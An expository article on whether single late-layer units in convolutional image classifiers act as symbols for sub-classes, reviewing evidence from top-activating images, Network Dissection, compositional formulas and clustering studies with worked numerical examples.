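# Do units in the last convolutional layer of image classifiers act as symbols for sub-classes?

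## The claim, and what it would take for a unit to be a symbol

An image classifier is a program that assigns a picture to one category, such as "apple", "mushroom" or "trolleybus", from a fixed list. Most classifiers in this field are convolutional neural networks, which have many layers. Each layer applies small learned filters to the output of the layer before it. The networks are usually trained on a version of ImageNet with about 1.2 million photographs and 1,000 class labels.

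During training, an algorithm adjusts the filters step by step so that the program's answers match the labels as closely as possible. The labels are its only guidance. A photograph of an apple on a branch and one of apple slices on a plate have the same label, and nothing in the training data marks the difference.

Researchers who inspect trained classifiers find single filters late in the network that respond most strongly to one view or variety of a class. Some of them conclude that the network has formed its own symbols, which divide each class into sub-classes. This conclusion goes well beyond the observation, and how far beyond depends on how the last layers of a classifier work.

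### From a late-layer map to a class score

Each filter in a convolutional layer produces a channel, which is a grid of numbers with one value for each position in the image. A channel can be drawn as a map over the image. A "unit" is either one channel of a convolutional layer or one neuron of a fully connected layer, which has no spatial grid. The last convolutional layer is the final layer that still has a map. The classifier head comes after it and turns late-layer activations into class scores.

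He, Zhang and colleagues (2015), in *Deep Residual Learning for Image Recognition*, introduced ResNet-50, a network with a very short head. Its last convolutional stage has 2,048 channels, each with a map of 7 × 7 values. The network averages the 49 values of each map, which gives one number per unit and image, the pooled activation a_i. A single linear layer then computes a score z_k for each output class k, that is, for each of the 1,000 categories that the network has learned to name:

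z_k = Σ_i w_ki a_i + b_k

The weight w_ki sets how much unit i counts toward the score for class k, and b_k is a constant for that class. The softmax function converts the scores into probabilities, and the class with the highest score is the network's answer.

Zhou, Khosla and colleagues (2015), in *Learning Deep Features for Discriminative Localization*, used the same form of head. They set the constant to zero, with little to no effect on classification. Because the score is a sum, they could trace it back to positions in the image and map the regions that raise a class's score. The sum also means that unit i adds exactly w_ki a_i to the score of class k, regardless of the other units' activations.

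In ResNet-50, each block of layers adds its result to the block's own input, channel by channel, and then sets negative values to zero. The values that enter the average for a "unit in the last convolutional layer" of a ResNet therefore combine contributions from several blocks, not just the last filter's output. They are never negative, so the unit can lower a class's score only through a negative weight.

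VGG-16, an older network, ends differently. Its last convolutional layer, conv5_3, has 512 channels, each with a 14 × 14 map of values. A pooling step keeps the largest value in each 2 × 2 square, which leaves 7 × 7 values per channel, or 25,088 in total. These feed a fully connected layer of 4,096 units, then another of the same size, then the 1,000 class scores, so no weight connects a conv5_3 channel directly to the "apple" score. A channel's effect on that score depends on where in the image the channel is active and on the activations of the other channels.

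Zhou and colleagues had to modify VGG to fit their formula. They removed everything after conv5_3, added a new convolutional layer with 1,024 units, and trained the result further. The network's first answer was then wrong 33.4% of the time, up from 31.2%. A similar change to AlexNet, an earlier network, raised the error from 42.6% to 51.1%. The fully connected layers had evidently contributed to accuracy. In ResNet-50, the last convolutional layer is the final stage before the scores, but in VGG-16 three layers of weights still follow it. A finding about a neuron in one of VGG-16's 4,096-unit layers therefore does not automatically apply to conv5_3.

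### Two statements in one claim

A sub-class is a subset of one output class whose images share a visible characteristic that the training labels do not mark. The claim is that single units in the last convolutional layer respond to sub-classes and that these units are symbols, but either part can be true without the other.

The sub-class claim has a forerunner in *Do Convolutional Neural Networks Learn Class Hierarchy?* (Alsallakh, Jourabloo and colleagues, 2017), which presents a visualisation tool for inspecting classifiers. The user selects a class and a layer. The tool then correlates the layer's responses to every pair of images in the class and reorders the resulting matrix so that similar images are next to each other. Blocks in the matrix suggest what Alsallakh and colleagues called latent subclasses, such as cut and full apples. Their illustration shows several types of mushroom,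 with red mushrooms as one block. They noted that such subclasses activate different feature detectors but can still activate the same output unit, because the final fully connected layers combine many features into one class score.

This is close to the first statement but does not establish it, because the matrix compares responses across a whole layer. Blocks would also appear if each sub-class had a characteristic pattern over hundreds of units but no unit of its own.

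Late units may also stand for something other than sub-classes. Alsallakh and colleagues looked at the four units most relevant to the class "strawberry" at an intermediate layer of GoogLeNet, another ImageNet classifier. One responded to red objects, one to dotted objects, one to objects with bumps, and one to natural objects with a triangular shape. These are attributes rather than kinds of strawberry, and the network combines them to recognize the class. Unripe and greyscale strawberries did not activate the "red" unit, and the network often misclassified them. A unit for redness might still be a good symbol, but it would stand for a property that strawberries share with other red objects.

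Conversely, a unit could respond to a sub-class without acting much like a symbol. For example, it might respond to cut apples more than to anything else, but its activation might rise so gradually from whole apples through halves to slices that no value marks where "cut" begins.

The late layers are the natural place to look for either. Alsallakh and colleagues found units in a later layer of GoogLeNet that picked out wheeled vehicles specifically, but none in an early layer. *Searching for internal symbols underlying deep learning* (2024) reported a similar trend for ResNet-18, a smaller relative of ResNet-50. What that paper calls symbols were rarely specific to a class in early layers and more often so in late ones.

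### Whole apples and cut apples

Two sub-class units could both contribute to the score for one class. Suppose that only two units have nonzero weights for "apple". Unit 1 responds to whole apples and unit 2 to cut apples. Both weights are 2, and the constant is zero.

| Image | Unit 1 (whole) | Unit 2 (cut) | Score for "apple" |
|---|---|---|---|
| Whole apple | 3 | 0 | 6 |
| Cut apple | 0 | 3 | 6 |
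| Both in one picture | 3 | 3 | 12 |
| No apple | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Unclear case | 1.5 | 1.5 | 6 |

If the strongest competing class scores 5, "apple" wins whenever at least one of the two units is fully active, so the head acts like the logical rule "whole apple OR cut apple". This rule depends on the competitor's score as well as the weights. If the competitor scores 9, "apple" wins with the same weights only when both units are active, and the rule becomes an AND.

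The last row of the table is harder to read symbolically. Both units are half active, and the score is again 6. With a cut-off of 2 between "off" and "on", both units count as off, so the OR rule gives "no apple", but the network outputs "apple". The OR describes the network accurately only when each unit's activation is close to one of its two extremes.

Training on class labels at least permits this arrangement. The training loss depends on the late-layer activations only through the class scores. Whole apples at (3, 0) and cut apples at (0, 3) receive the same score for "apple", so keeping them apart does not increase the loss as far as that class is concerned.

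But training does not require it either. A single unit that responds with 3 to every apple, whole or cut, also gives a score of 6. So do two units that both respond with 1.5 to every apple. ResNet-50's linear layer computes 1,000 scores from 2,048 pooled activations, so there are at least 1,048 independent ways to change the activations without changing any score. Arrangements that differ only in these ways fit the labels equally well.

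Other factors may favor separate units for sub-classes. Whole and cut apples look different, so earlier filters respond to them differently, and merging them takes extra processing. The competing classes matter too. If a whole apple is easily mistaken for an orange and a cut apple is not, separate units let the head treat them differently. These are plausible reasons for sub-class units to form, but they are not based on observation.

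A theoretical result known as "neural collapse" points the other way. It predicts that by the end of training, the last-layer activations of all images in a class gather at a single point, which would erase sub-classes. *Are Neurons Actually Collapsed?* explains that the simplified model behind this result ignores the input images and depends only on their labels. The paper tested ResNet-18 on a set of small photographs labeled with only five broad super-classes, and the last-layer activations still showed a finer cluster structure. The layer as a whole therefore reflects differences between images that are not in the labels, but this does not show that each cluster has its own unit.

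Training can be designed to encourage sub-class units. *Automatic Discoveries of Physical and Semantic Concepts via Association Priors* (2016) did this on CIFAR-100, a set of small images with 20 super-classes and 100 finer classes. The network was trained only on the super-class labels, yet units in its penultimate layer came to match the finer classes. However, the method grouped these units by super-class in advance, and the layer had 100 units, the same as the number of finer classes. The result shows that a network can have sub-class units, but it is weak evidence that an ordinary classifier would develop them.

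### Symbols and codes

The second half of the claim draws on an old distinction in AI research between symbolic and sub-symbolic systems. Stan, Sciavicco and Napoletano (2026), in *Symbols and Neurons*, describe symbolic AI as the manipulation of discrete entities that people can interpret, such as logical predicates. It typically produces rules like "IF age is over 60 AND the person smokes THEN the risk is high". Sub-symbolic systems, typically neural networks, work on numbers instead, and their knowledge is spread across many weights.

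A related distinction is between localist codes, in which one unit stands for one thing, and distributed codes, in which a pattern over many units stands for one thing and each unit takes part in many patterns. According to *Localist LLMs with Recruitment Learning* (2025), the traditional trade-off is that localist codes are easy to inspect and change, while distributed codes help a network generalise because related concepts share units. Wang, Haarer and colleagues (2025) connect the two distinctions in *Taxonomic Networks*. In their account, people call neural representations sub-symbolic because a single human symbol corresponds to the joint activity of many neurons. A neuron that responds to only one feature comes closer to a symbol.

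Researchers have long disagreed about this question for image classifiers. *Are there any 'object detectors' in the hidden layers of CNNs* (2020) identified three camps at the time. Some researchers reported "grandmother cells", units that each encode one whole object. Others described units as object detectors but rejected the term "grandmother cells", and a third group emphasized that networks learn distributed representations. These views can be compatible for a network as a whole. *When and where do feed-forward neural networks learn localist representations?* (2018) showed examples of interpretable local codes in an otherwise distributed network.

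Some of this work measured selectivity, which is how much more a unit responds to one class or concept than to others. *Understanding trained CNNs by indexing neuron selectivity* (2017) proposed that localist codes might correspond to units selective for one class, and distributed codes to units selective for several. The classes here are the training labels, so a unit for cut apples and a unit for all apples would both count as selective for "apple". Class selectivity alone therefore cannot reveal a sub-class.

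A localist layer can be built by design. Lee, Lanza and Wermter (2023), in *From Neural Activations to Concepts*, discuss concept bottleneck models, in which each unit of one layer represents one concept, such as wing colour, and the class decision uses only these units. In the original models, people label the concepts in the training images beforehand. The claim that similar units arise in ordinary classifiers without such labels is much stronger.

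Not everyone accepts that symbols inside a network should be single units. In *The Roles of Symbols in Neural-based AI*, Silver and Mitchell (2023) define a symbol as a mark, sign or object that refers to a concept, and regard it primarily as a means of communication between agents. They assume that brains and deep networks encode both the symbol and its concept as distributed patterns. On this account, the word "cut" on a label would be the symbol, and a unit for cut apples would at most be part of the network's encoding of a concept.

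McCoy, Soulos and colleagues (2026) separate "symbolic" from "localist" in *The Emergent Symbolic Structure of Artificial Neural Networks*. They studied seven large language models and a range of small networks trained to manipulate lists. They approximated the networks' internal vectors with an equation that pairs each element with its position, such as "doctor" with "subject". Replacing the original vectors with these approximations left the networks' behaviour largely unchanged. They could also edit a vector to move the word "clever" from the doctor to the lawyer, and the model behaved accordingly. The structure lies in the whole vector, and individual entries need not mean anything. The study did not cover image classifiers, but it shows that a network can have symbolic structure without symbolic units. Finding that a classifier's units are not symbols would therefore not settle whether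 the classifier has symbolic structure.

### Conditions for a symbolic unit

Testing the claim requires a definition of "symbol" that a unit can fail to meet. To be a symbol in the strict sense, a unit must meet five conditions, which need different kinds of evidence.

The unit should be close to two-valued, with an activation near zero for most images and near a single high value for the rest. A histogram of its activations over a large set of images can test this, as can replacing each activation with one of two fixed values and counting how many of the network's classifications change. The strongest responses alone can't test it because they come from only one end of the scale. Applying a threshold doesn't help either, because it makes every unit look two-valued.

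Average pooling complicates this first condition. Suppose a channel takes the value 1 wherever the image shows a cut apple and 0 elsewhere. The pooled activation is about 0.1 if the apple covers 5 of the 49 positions, and about 0.6 if it covers 30. The head therefore receives a graded value even though the map is two-valued, so studies should state whether they examined the map or the pooled activation.

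The unit should also have one meaning, which rules out polysemantic units, those that respond strongly to several unrelated things. Testing this requires images from the whole range of the unit's activations, and preferably a comparison with independently labelled concepts. The result can depend on the vocabulary used to describe the unit. Alsallakh and colleagues found units that responded to both wheeled vehicles and mammals, and explained this by a pose that the two groups share. Such a unit has two meanings if the only available terms are "vehicle" and "mammal", but one if there is a term for the pose. Lee and colleagues describe methods that allow logical combinations of concepts, such as "(water OR river) AND NOT blue", which fit a unit's behaviour more closely. But if descriptions can grow without limit, almost any unit can be given "one" meaning and so meet the condition.

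If a unit is a symbol, its meaning should stay the same in every context. A unit may respond to cut apples on kitchen boards but not to cut apples in grass. Test images from the same source as the training images are unlikely to reveal this. A suitable test is to change the input on purpose, for example by replacing the background or moving the object into an unfamiliar scene. Silver and Mitchell expect this kind of variation to be normal. In their example, the neural pattern for "tomato" may differ depending on whether a person is thinking of eating it or throwing it.

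The network's answers must also depend on the unit in a way that fits its supposed meaning. Lee and colleagues point to a known weakness of probing, which trains a separate classifier to read a concept from a layer. The probe may pick up a correlation that plays no role in the network's decision. Ablation, which sets a unit's activation to zero or another fixed value, is a more direct test. In the apple example, removing unit 2 lowers the score of a cut apple from 6 to 0 and leaves a whole apple at 6. If both scores fell equally, the unit would matter to the class but not as a unit for cut apples. In ResNet-50, the head weights already show how a unit affects each score. VGG-16 has no such weights, so the effect can only be found by intervening on the unit.

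Finally, it should be possible to combine the unit with others in a logical rule. The usual test is to extract a set of rules from the network and measure its fidelity, the share of inputs on which the rules give the same answer as the network. High fidelity supports the rule set as a whole, but it does not show that each unit in the rules has a stable meaning, since a rule over units that nobody can name may predict the network's answers just as well. Stan and colleagues add that putting rules in symbolic form does not guarantee that people will understand them, because much depends on how long the rules are and how their terms are named. Wang and colleagues argue that even a network whose units all behaved like symbols would still have no specialised means of manipulating them, so the rules may describe what a classifier computes even if it never executes them.

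## Images that activate a unit most strongly

Much of the support for the claim that units act as symbols for sub-classes comes from a simple procedure for finding out what a unit responds to. A researcher runs a large set of images through the network, records the unit's pooled activation for each one, and looks at the images with the highest activations. If these images share a property, the researcher names the unit after it. For example, a unit whose nine strongest images all show cut apples becomes the "cut apple" unit.

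The order of the list depends on how the unit's map is reduced to a single number. The maximum needs only one strong response, so a small slice of apple in a corner can put an image at the top. The average favours images in which the response covers a large area. *Neural Activation Patterns (NAPs)* (Bäuerle, Jönsson and Ropinski, 2022) grouped images by their activations at an early layer of Inception V3, an ImageNet classifier, and found that this choice changed the groups. The maximum put photographs on an artificial white background together with photographs that merely had a bright area, while the average and standard deviation together put most of the white-background photographs in their own group. In ResNet-50 the head receives the average, so ranking by the maximum may promote images in which the unit adds little to any class score.

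Someone then has to judge whether the top images have anything in common. People did this in early studies, but vision-language models, which accept both images and text, now make some of these judgments. *DUNE* (2026) shows three such models two grids, each with the nine images that activate one unit most strongly, and asks which grid is more coherent. Under its instructions, a unit is coherent if most of the images share an object category, part, colour, texture, material, shape or other attribute. In one pair, a model described the first grid as small dogs of various breeds. The second grid contained a mix of fish, cats, a puppy, a roof and a person in water.

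The "small dogs" grid easily passes this test, but it would not support the sub-class claim for an ImageNet classifier. ImageNet has separate labels for many dog breeds, so a unit for small dogs is broader than any one output class. The procedure measures only coherence, not whether the images form a sub-class of an output class.

### Lamp units in a scene classifier

In *Object Detectors Emerge in Deep Scene CNNs*, Zhou, Khosla and colleagues (2014) applied the procedure to two networks with AlexNet's architecture. One was trained on the 1,000 object categories of ImageNet and the other on 2.4 million photographs in 205 scene categories, such as "bedroom" and "art gallery". The last convolutional layer of each network has 256 channels. The researchers examined these channels after a pooling step, pool5, which shrinks each map from 13 × 13 to 6 × 6 values. They also examined several earlier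 layers.

"Object Detectors Emerge in Deep Scene CNNs" ran about 200,000 images through each network, roughly half of them scenes and half single objects, and kept the images that activated each unit most strongly. To find which part of an image mattered, it covered 11 × 11 pixel patches at about 5,000 positions and recorded how much the activation changed. A pool5 unit in the scene network can receive input from a region 195 pixels wide, but the region that mattered was about 72 pixels wide on average, which suits an object better than a whole room.

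Workers on Amazon Mechanical Turk, an online marketplace for small paid tasks, then saw 60 images per unit, with only the relevant region visible. They named the common theme in their own words, marked the images that did not fit it, and assigned the theme to one of six levels, from simple elements and colours to whole scenes. Each task included three images with very low activations, and workers could submit only if they rejected all three. A unit's precision was the percentage of its images that fitted the theme.

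About 60% of the units in each layer had a precision above 75%. Late units were therefore not much easier to name than early ones, but their themes were more often objects and scenes, while those of early units were mostly colours and simple elements. In pool5 of the scene network, 141 of the 256 units detected objects, even though the network was trained without object labels.

Six pool5 units in the scene network detected lamps, and each responded to a particular type of lamp. Nine others detected people at different scales or engaged in different activities. This comes very close to the sub-class claim, since single units in the last convolutional layer seem to divide a category into visible varieties without any labels for those varieties.

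But "lamp" is not an output class of this network. Lamps appear in bedrooms, dining rooms and hotel lobbies, so a unit for one type of lamp detects an object that several output classes share. It does not divide any of those classes as a unit for cut apples would divide "apple". The ImageNet network is a better comparison. Fifteen of its pool5 units detected dogs, and several more detected parts of dogs. Zhou and colleagues remark that its units tend to follow the categories in the training labels. A dog unit might cover many breeds, one breed, or one view of one breed, and only the last would be a sub-class unit.

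The number of units for an object correlated at 0.54 with how often the object appeared in annotated scenes, and at 0.84 with how often it was the most informative object for telling scenes apart. This suggests that training produces units mainly for distinctions that help separate the output classes. If so, there is less reason to expect a unit for cut apples, unless cut and whole apples resemble different competing classes.

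The six lamp units could also be redundant rather than dividing lamps into sub-classes. In *Throwing light on black boxes*, a philosophical paper about such detectors, López-Rubio agrees that networks learn visual categories that no one taught them, but says that several units typically learn slightly different versions of the same category. A typical door activates almost all of the door units, while a borderline case activates only some.

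Counting how many of the six units respond to the same lamp would decide between the two readings. The top images don't show this, because a lamp might activate all six units but rank among the top images for only one. López-Rubio also denies that convolutional networks process symbols at all, so this defence of emergent categories does not extend to the claim that units act as symbols.

### One unit with several kinds of image

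The images that activate a unit most strongly may also fall into several distinct kinds. *Multifaceted Feature Visualization* (Nguyen, Yosinski and Clune, 2016) introduced a method to separate these kinds, which it called facets. It used a close variant of AlexNet that ends in three fully connected layers: fc6 and fc7, with 4,096 units each, and fc8, with one unit per output class.

For the class "bell pepper", they recorded the fc7 activations of each of the roughly 1,300 training images. They compressed each image's 4,096 activations to 50 numbers and then to a point on a plane, and sorted the points into ten clusters. They averaged the 15 images nearest to each cluster's centre, which gave ten blurred pictures. An algorithm then changed the pixels of each picture step by step to increase the activation of the "bell pepper" unit in fc8.

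The results were recognisably different: a single red pepper on white, several red peppers, yellow peppers, green peppers on the plant, and green peppers on a cutting board. For "movie theater", the method produced rows of seats, façades by day and façades by night. These are plausible sub-classes, but the class unit itself responds to all of them, as it must for the classifier to work. The clusters came from the whole of fc7, so the experiment does not show that any single unit, in fc7 or in the last convolutional layer, responds to only one variety.

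The varieties also depended partly on choices outside the network. Nguyen and colleagues set the number of clusters to ten by hand and called the true number of facets an open question. When they started from a picture of a cut or stuffed pepper, the algorithm usually turned it into something like a whole one. They suggested that cut and whole peppers share too many details, that the network never learned to connect the stuffing with the class, or that whole peppers are much more common. If the second explanation is right, a difference obvious to people has little influence on this network's class score.

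They also applied the method to units in earlier layers. In the first two convolutional layers, the facets of a unit looked much alike. From the third layer on, they differed, first in pose and colour, and in later layers in the number and type of objects. One unit's facets included a close-up of an ostrich's face and a pair of ostriches in the distance. This seems to count against the sub-class claim, since a unit that stands for one view of ostriches should not respond to another.

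However, the sampling exaggerates the variety. For each hidden unit, Nguyen and colleagues used the 1,000 images, out of 50,000 in the validation set, that activated it most strongly. The validation set has 50 images per class, so at least 950 of those 1,000 come from outside any given class, and even a perfect unit for cut apples would have looked mixed. They also tried smaller samples, down to 25 images, but reported only that the pictures did not improve.

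The most striking mixtures came from the fully connected layers. One fc6 unit produced a picture that combined a turtle with a scuba diver, and the 15 images that activated it most strongly also included whales and sharks. Nguyen and colleagues suggested that it might be a "something underwater" unit, or that their clusters had failed to separate unrelated things. Two other visualisation methods did not show which explanation was right. Units in convolutional layers more often showed a single, centred object, so mixed units in fc6 and fc7 are weak evidence about the last convolutional layer of the same network.

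*Conceptual Content in Deep Convolutional Neural Networks* (2018) seems to reach the opposite conclusion about depth. It counted how many classes activated each unit in the convolutional layers of VGG-16 and found that units in lower layers were more likely to respond to dissimilar classes. The two results can both be true because they count different things. A unit that responds to ostriches from near and far responds to one class but two views, and only the number of views is relevant to sub-classes. The same limit applies to *Understanding trained CNNs by indexing neuron selectivity*, where the top image crops for highly selective units clearly belonged to one class.

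Some units respond strongly to unrelated kinds of images. *Disentangling Neuron Representations with Concept Vectors* (2023) describes one, in a layer of 2,048 units, that responds strongly to both apples and sports images. If the few images that activate it most strongly were all of apples, it would seem to be an apple unit.

### Clusters over a whole layer

Several studies look for groups of images within a class by comparing activations across an entire layer. The tool by Alsallakh and colleagues that found blocks of cut and full apples does this. *Searching for internal symbols underlying deep learning* does too, and its vocabulary is the closest to the claim. Its "symbols" are clusters of responses within a layer, and a cluster can depend on hundreds of units at once.

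Those clusters do carry enough information about an image to predict which of 78 classes it belongs to, with accuracy significantly above the chance rate of 1 in 78. This was true in the last stage of ResNet-18 and in earlier layers. Accuracy did not rise steadily with the number of clusters, and many clusters seemed redundant. A symbol system should have a definite number of symbols, but the exact number of clusters had little effect on accuracy, which suggests that the boundaries between clusters come partly from the method.

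Bäuerle and colleagues used a method that does not fix the number of groups in advance, and similarly found that in most layers the number grew as they added images. They reduced each channel's map to one or two numbers, rescaled every unit to the same range, and searched for dense groups of at least five images. A group of night-time pictures appeared in the training data of a small network but not in its test data.

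Their clearest example of sub-classes comes from a small network for handwritten digits, whose first convolutional layer separated the digit "1" into three groups: leaning left, leaning right, and upright. But these strokes already differ in their pixels, and the first layer is still close to the pixels, so an untrained network might well separate them too. The grouping shows that the first layer preserves the difference, but it doesn't show that training created it.

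Kroeger and Bindschaedler (2025), in *Cluster Paths*, recorded which cluster each image belonged to at each of several layers. In one experiment they planted a shortcut, so they knew what the network had learned. They trained a small convolutional network to tell cats from dogs and added a coloured patch to each picture, which was red for cats and blue for dogs 90% of the time. The network was right on 96.5% of test images with these patches but only 54% when the patch colours were random, so it had learned almost nothing about the animals.

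They clustered the activations of 10,000 images at the third convolutional block and at three fully connected layers. Nearly all of the images followed one of three paths:

| Images on the path | Cats | Dogs | Patch colour |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4,578 | 52 | 4,526 | almost all blue |
| 4,572 | 4,531 | 41 | almost all red |
| 847 | 416 | 431 | mixed |

The second path's group includes 41 dogs, which are there because of a red patch. All but five images in the group have the patch, so at least 36 of the dogs must have it. Anyone who looked at a sample would call it the cat group, and that label would fit 99% of the images but be wrong about the network.

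The third path contains 416 cats and just as many dogs. Its cats differ visibly from the other cats in a way the class label does not mark, but they do not form a sub-class of "cat", because the clusters separate images by a property of the patch that is found in both classes. These images shared a cluster with the red-patch images at the convolutional block and split off only at the last fully connected layer. A third group could not have appeared at the convolutional block, because Kroeger and Bindschaedler had allowed only two clusters there.

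None of these cluster studies shows that a sub-class has its own unit. *Automatic Discoveries of Physical and Semantic Concepts via Association Priors* found no sub-class clusters without its grouping of units.

### How much the top images reveal

In the 2014 scene study, workers saw 60 images for each unit, about 0.03% of the dataset. The images in such a small sample can all share a theme even when most of the images that activate the unit don't fit it. Suppose a dataset has 100 pictures of cut apples. A unit's activation is above 4 for 20 of them and between 2 and 4 for the other 80. It is also between 2 and 4 for 2,000 pictures of other things, and below 2 for the rest of the dataset. The top 20 images all show cut apples. But if any value above 2 counts as active, only 100 of the 2,100 images that activate the unit show cut apples, or about 5%.

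The classifier head also receives the unit's lower activations. With average pooling and a linear layer, an activation of 3 adds three quarters as much to a class score as an activation of 4, whatever the image shows. The name "cut apple" would therefore describe the images that activate the unit most strongly, but not most of the unit's contributions to class scores.

López-Rubio defines a unit's category using all images that activate the unit above some threshold, not only those that activate it most. If images from more than one category pass the threshold, the definition assigns the unit to the category with the highest activation. The unit that responds to both apples and sports images would therefore be assigned only the category that activates it more. This rule is convenient for naming units, but it cannot test whether a unit has one meaning, because it excludes polysemantic units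 by definition.

People are also good at finding themes. In the study of scene networks, each worker came up with a theme and then judged which images fitted it, so a vague theme could produce high precision. The three planted images helped detect careless workers, but not workers who applied a theme too loosely. A better control would include groups of images that do not come from any unit, to measure how often people find a theme in them.

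Bäuerle and colleagues asked eight machine-learning practitioners to name groups of images and reported high agreement, but the researchers had selected those groups for their paper's figures. The researchers caution that people may agree on a concept that does not reflect how the network treats the images. Comparing two grids, as *DUNE* does, at least gives the person judging a theme something to compare it with.

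Sometimes the theme comes from the dataset. In a late layer of ResNet-50 V2, a revised version of ResNet-50, Bäuerle and colleagues found a group of images that all showed people holding fish. When they checked ImageNet's training images for the tench, a freshwater fish, almost all of them also showed a person holding the fish, so the pose barely divides the class. With so few other tench pictures to compare, we cannot tell from the images whether the network responds to the fish, the person or the combination.

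In a stricter test, participants study a unit's strongest images, then predict which of two new photographs activates the unit more. Guessing gives a score of 50%, so a higher score shows that the top images conveyed something about the unit's behaviour. Researchers have used large psychophysics experiments to measure how interpretable units are, and have since automated the measurement.

A good score proves little if one photograph comes from the top of the unit's range and the other from the bottom, because a participant then needs only a rough idea of what the unit responds to. A participant who thinks that the cut-apple unit responds to all apples will still choose correctly between a cut apple and a truck. A test for a sub-class must use two photographs from the same output class, such as a cut apple and a whole one. It should also include pairs from the middle of the range, where a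 symbolic unit would have very few images.

*Linking in Style* (2024) studied units without ranking images. It connected the penultimate layer of a classifier to an image generator, then varied one unit's activation in small steps to show how the generated picture changed. Some units controlled a recognisable feature, such as colour or the apparent gender of a person. One unit changed the size of a mushroom's cap across different classes of fungi.

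This is better evidence of a stable meaning than a grid of top images, because it covers a range of activations and several classes. It also describes a different kind of unit from the one in the claim, since cap size varies continuously and the unit has the same effect in more than one class. The unit's strongest images might all show mushrooms with large caps, and a researcher who saw only those could easily conclude that it represents a category of large-capped mushrooms rather than cap size.

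## Matching units to labelled concepts

To match a unit to a labelled concept, researchers start with a fixed list of concepts, mark where each one appears in a large set of images, and compute which one best matches the unit's activations. This separates choosing the name from judging how well it fits, whereas the same person often does both when naming a unit after the images that activate it most strongly.

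This method can only give a unit a name from its list of labelled concepts. If the list contains "apple" but not "cut apple", a unit that responds only to cut apples will get the label "apple" or no label. The method can therefore find sub-class units only if the list has concepts narrower than the network's output classes, and most of the lists in use have few or none.

### An overlap score for one unit

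The best-known of these methods is Network Dissection, which dates from 2017. Bau, Zhu and colleagues (2020), in *Understanding the Role of Individual Units in a Deep Neural Network*, used a later version of it. They enlarge the unit's map to the size of the image by interpolating between its values. They then find the value that the unit exceeds at only 1% of positions across all images, and treat every position above this threshold as active. A segmentation model, which is a separate network that outlines objects, marks the positions that show each concept. The last step is to compute the intersection over union, or IoU:

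IoU = (positions that are active and show the concept) / (positions that are active, show the concept, or both)

Both counts run over the whole image set. An IoU of 1 means the unit is active exactly where the concept appears, and 0 means the two never overlap. The concept with the highest IoU becomes the unit's label. Bau and colleagues leave out units whose best IoU is below 4% when they summarize a layer.

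To see how the score treats a sub-class, suppose we have three images of 100 positions each and, to keep the numbers simple, a threshold looser than 1%.

| Image | Positions showing an apple | Active positions | Active positions on the apple |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cut apple | 20 | 12 | 10 |
| Whole apple | 30 | 0 | 0 |
| No apple | 0 | 8 | 0 |

The unit is active at 20 positions, and 10 of them are on the cut apple. For the concept "cut apple", the union is 20 + 20 − 10 = 30 positions, so the IoU is 10/30, or 33%. For "apple", the union is 50 + 20 − 10 = 60 positions, so the IoU is 10/60, or 17%. If both terms are on the list, the method correctly labels the unit "cut apple". If only "apple" is on the list, the method labels the unit "apple" with a score far above the cut-off, and the result does not show that the unit does not respond to whole apples.

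### Concepts in the last convolutional layer of VGG-16

Bau and colleagues applied the method to a VGG-16 network trained on 1.8 million photographs in 365 scene categories. Their list had 1,825 concepts. The 512 units of conv5_3, the last convolutional layer, matched 51 types of object, 22 object parts, 12 materials and 8 colours. Two layers earlier, units matched only 28 types of object but slightly more object parts. As in the earlier scene classifier, the training labels named no objects.

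Bau and colleagues labelled unit 150 "airplane", with an IoU of 9.0%. Five of the training categories relate to aviation: airfield, airport terminal, hangar, landing deck and runway. None of them is "airplane", and many pictures of these scenes contain no airplane. They then tested the unit on ImageNet, which was not used to train the network. A simple threshold on the unit's peak activation separated airliners and warplanes from all other classes with a balanced accuracy of 85.6%, where guessing gives 50%. This is good evidence that the unit's meaning carries over to another dataset.

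The airplane unit is weaker evidence for sub-classes. It separates airfields with airplanes from airfields without them, a distinction the labels do not make, but it does the same for hangars and runways. Like the lamp units in the earlier scene classifier, it detects an object that several output classes share. The concept list contains objects, parts, materials and colours, but no term for a variety of one scene.

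A cut-off of 4% also lets through some very loose matches. If the active area and the concept's area are equally large, an IoU of 4% requires only about 8% of the active area to lie on the concept, and the airplane unit's IoU of 9% would require about 17%. La Rosa, Gilpin and Capobianco (2023), in *Towards a fuller understanding of neurons with Clustered Compositional Explanations*, measured this share in the last layer of ResNet-18 and found that, on average, only 14% of a unit's strongly active area fell on the concept that Network Dissection had chosen for it.

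Some of this mismatch comes from the measurement. A 14 × 14 map is too coarse to trace the outline of an airplane, even if the unit detects airplanes well. The segmentation model also makes mistakes, with an average IoU of only 23.4% for objects. A low cut-off is a sensible way to allow for these errors, but it can also let wrong labels through.

The same cut-off is too strict for rare concepts. Under the 1% rule, every unit counts as active at 1% of positions, even if its concept covers far less. Suppose cut apples cover 0.02% of all positions. A unit that responds to every one of them would have an IoU of at most 0.02/1, or 2%, and would fail. If one image in 1,000 shows an apple and the apple fills half the image, apples cover 0.05% of positions, so a unit for cut apples could reach 4% only if at least four fifths of the apples were cut. With ImageNet's photographs, Network Dissection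 would therefore miss most sub-class units even if its list contained the right words. Letting the share of active positions differ from unit to unit would avoid the problem.

### Formulas instead of single words

In *Compositional Explanations of Neurons*, Mu and Andreas (2020) described each unit with a logical formula instead of a single word. They studied the 512 units in the last convolutional layer of a ResNet-18 trained on scenes, and drew concepts from a list of 1,105 scenes, objects, parts and colours. For each unit, their program starts with the ten concepts with the highest IoU. It combines each of them with other concepts using AND, OR and NOT, keeps the ten best formulas, and repeats this until the formulas reach a maximum length.

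A single-word label could make a fairly general unit look highly specialised. Network Dissection had labelled unit 106 "bullring", with an IoU of 5%. A formula of ten concepts raised the IoU to 17%. It included baseball fields, tennis courts, volleyball courts and other sports grounds, but excluded football fields.

Mu and Andreas inspected the formulas of 128 randomly chosen units and judged that 31% of the units responded to at least some unrelated things. The other 88 fell into three groups. In the largest group, of 50 units, the words in each formula were clearly related, such as different kinds of tower. In the second largest, of 28 units, the words had little in common but the things looked alike. For example, one unit's formula was "cradle OR autobus OR fire escape". All three have vertical rails, for which the list of labelled concepts had no term.

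The formulas for the last ten units had the form "A AND NOT B", such as "(water OR river) AND NOT blue". These units are the best candidates for sub-class units in this study, since each responds to only part of a category. But the categories come from the concept list, and water, like lamps, can appear in many output classes.

The list includes scene names, which apply to every position in a picture, and the program evaluates each formula position by position. "Bedroom AND lamp" therefore marks the lamps in pictures of bedrooms, which partly describes the sub-class "bedroom with a lamp". "Bedroom AND NOT lamp" does not mean "bedroom without a lamp", because in a bedroom picture that contains a lamp it still marks everything except the lamp. For the same reason, no formula of this kind can describe a unit that responds because something is missing from the picture as a whole.

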